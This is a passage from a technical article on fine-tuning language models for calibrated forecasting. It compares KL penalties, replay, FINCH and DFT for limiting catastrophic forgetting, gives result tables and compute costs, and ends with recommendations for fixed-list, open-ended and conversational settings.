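Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested this penalty and replay on four Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They trained LoRA adapters on 1,000 examples from each of five writing tasks, such as simplifying text, and took the replay text from a public web corpus. The table shows average changes in points. General ability is the average score on six benchmarks, and task performance measures how closely the output matches a reference text.

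| Training | General ability | Task performance |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty, no replay | −15.4 | +2.5 |
| Penalty, β = 0.001 | −8.4 | +2.7 |
| Penalty, β = 0.01 | −1.2 | +1.8 |
| Penalty, β = 0.1 | 0.0 | +0.7 |
| One replay example per task example | −5.4 | +2.4 |
| Replay and β = 0.001 | −2.8 | +2.6 |
| Replay and β = 0.01 | +0.1 | +1.5 |

Without protection against forgetting, the largest model (14B) lost the most, falling 20.9 points to slightly below the untrained 1.5B model. Combining replay with a small penalty worked best. The next-token loss on public text reduced forgetting here but not in Marek and colleagues' experiment, so its effect seems to depend on the model and the text.

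The penalty also changes the best forecast. For a yes-or-no event with true probability $p$, setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero gives

$$\frac{\pi - p}{\pi(1 - \pi)} = \beta\left(\ln\frac{r}{1 - r} - \ln\frac{\pi}{1 - \pi}\right)$$

where $r$ is the original model's forecast and $\pi$ the new one. Here are the solutions for $p = 0.7$.

| Original model's forecast | Best forecast, β = 0.01 | Best forecast, β = 0.1 |
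|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.703 | 0.725 |
| 0.9999 | 0.717 | 0.816 |

A weight of 0.01 retained most of the general ability, and the bias at that weight is small even if the original model was almost certain. At 0.1 the bias can be serious, because the penalty preserves the overconfidence that the training is meant to remove.

More recent evidence casts doubt on whether the penalty helps. *Towards Continual Learning* (2026) used the same three penalty weights when fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on financial and scientific questions. The weaker penalties had essentially no effect on forgetting, and stronger ones could slow learning of the new task without restoring the lost abilities.

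One reason may be that drift on the new task poorly predicts drift elsewhere. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that the KL divergence on the new task reliably predicts forgetting, but *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate correlation of this kind on one dataset and often the reverse on another, though with only six fine-tuned models in each comparison. Marek and colleagues penalise drift on replay text, which is more direct because that is the kind of text the developer wants to protect.

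Prashant and colleagues' method, FINCH, adds no terms to the loss. It makes the learning rate inversely proportional to the square root of the current loss, so the model takes smaller steps when its predictions are far off. On the invented authors, Qwen3-4B reached 83.3% accuracy with FINCH, almost the same as with ordinary fine-tuning. Its general scores rose by 0.1 points, whereas ordinary fine-tuning lowered them by 9.6. FINCH also preserved the model's calibration better. It suits forecasting because it leaves the loss, and therefore the forecast that minimises it, unchanged.

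Some other methods limit forgetting by giving less weight to tokens to which the model assigns low probability. Prashant and colleagues tested one, DFT, which multiplies each token's gradient by the token's probability. The result is the gradient of the improper plain-probability loss from the previous section. DFT reduced forgetting to 1.1 points, but the model learned almost nothing about the authors (accuracy rose from 53.5% to 55.8%).

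### What each objective costs

Selection takes more compute than the full log loss when it compares the texts of the answers. The table shows how many tokens a model processes for a 400-token question with four 10-token answers.

| Objective | Tokens processed |
|---|---|
| Log loss on the right answer's text | 410 |
| Log loss or selection on letters, with the options in the prompt | about 440 |
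| Selection among answer texts, processing the question once | 440 |
| Selection among answer texts, repeating the question for each answer | 1,640 |

When the model answers with a letter, one forward pass gives the logits of all the options, so normalising over them takes almost no extra compute. GPT-1 processed the question again with each answer. T0 processes the question only once and then scores each answer, so in T-Few the median example needed 103 tokens with all the answers and 98 with only the correct one.

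Protecting against forgetting requires extra computation. Riemer and colleagues estimate that full fine-tuning takes 1.5 times as much computation with the KL penalty, because the original model must also process each example. With LoRA, the penalty doesn't require a second copy of the model in memory, since switching off the adapter restores the original. Adding one replay example per task example roughly doubles the computation if both are equally long. Making 20% of the steps replay steps increases the number of steps by a quarter.

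Selection also needs plausible wrong answers. If the right answer has probability 0.3 and the wrong answers have a total of 0.001, the selection loss is only 0.003, although the full log loss is 1.204. The model learns almost nothing from such a list. Developers can sample wrong answers from the model, as in LitCab, but they then have to check that none is a correct answer in different words.

The weight $\lambda$ also needs tuning, and accuracy is a poor way to choose it. In the match example, the combined loss moves the forecast from 0.70 to 0.767 or even 0.88 without changing the predicted winner. A developer should therefore compare values of $\lambda$ by the log loss on held-out forecasting questions, and check general ability on separate benchmarks. If several values preserve general ability equally well, the one with the lowest held-out log loss is best.

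### Fixed lists, open questions and conversation

For a fixed list of answers, the simplest choice is to give each answer a one-token label, put the options in the prompt and train on the full log loss. The normalised loss should work about as well if the developer also normalises at inference. A model used only for this task doesn't need a language-modelling term, unless there are so few examples that forgetting hurts performance on the task itself, as in PET. If the right answer may be missing from the list, the developer should use the full or censored loss, or add a "none of these" option.

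An open-ended question has no list of candidate answers to normalise over, so the natural objective is the full log loss on answers written in one standard form. When answers are long or can be worded in many ways, it is easier to train the model to judge whether a proposed answer is correct.

A model that must also hold conversations needs protection for its other abilities. If the forecasts can come from a separate adapter, as with Kapoor and colleagues' fine-tuned judge, the developer can switch the adapter off for conversation without losing any of those abilities. If one set of weights has to do both, the best-supported choice is the full log loss on outcomes plus replay of general text, preferably with the KL loss against the original model's predictions. The replay text should include conversations, as it did for Jupiter-N, a model built on Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super. The *Jupiter-N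 Technical Report* (2026) describes mixing chat data from Nemotron's original training with new examples generated by Nemotron.
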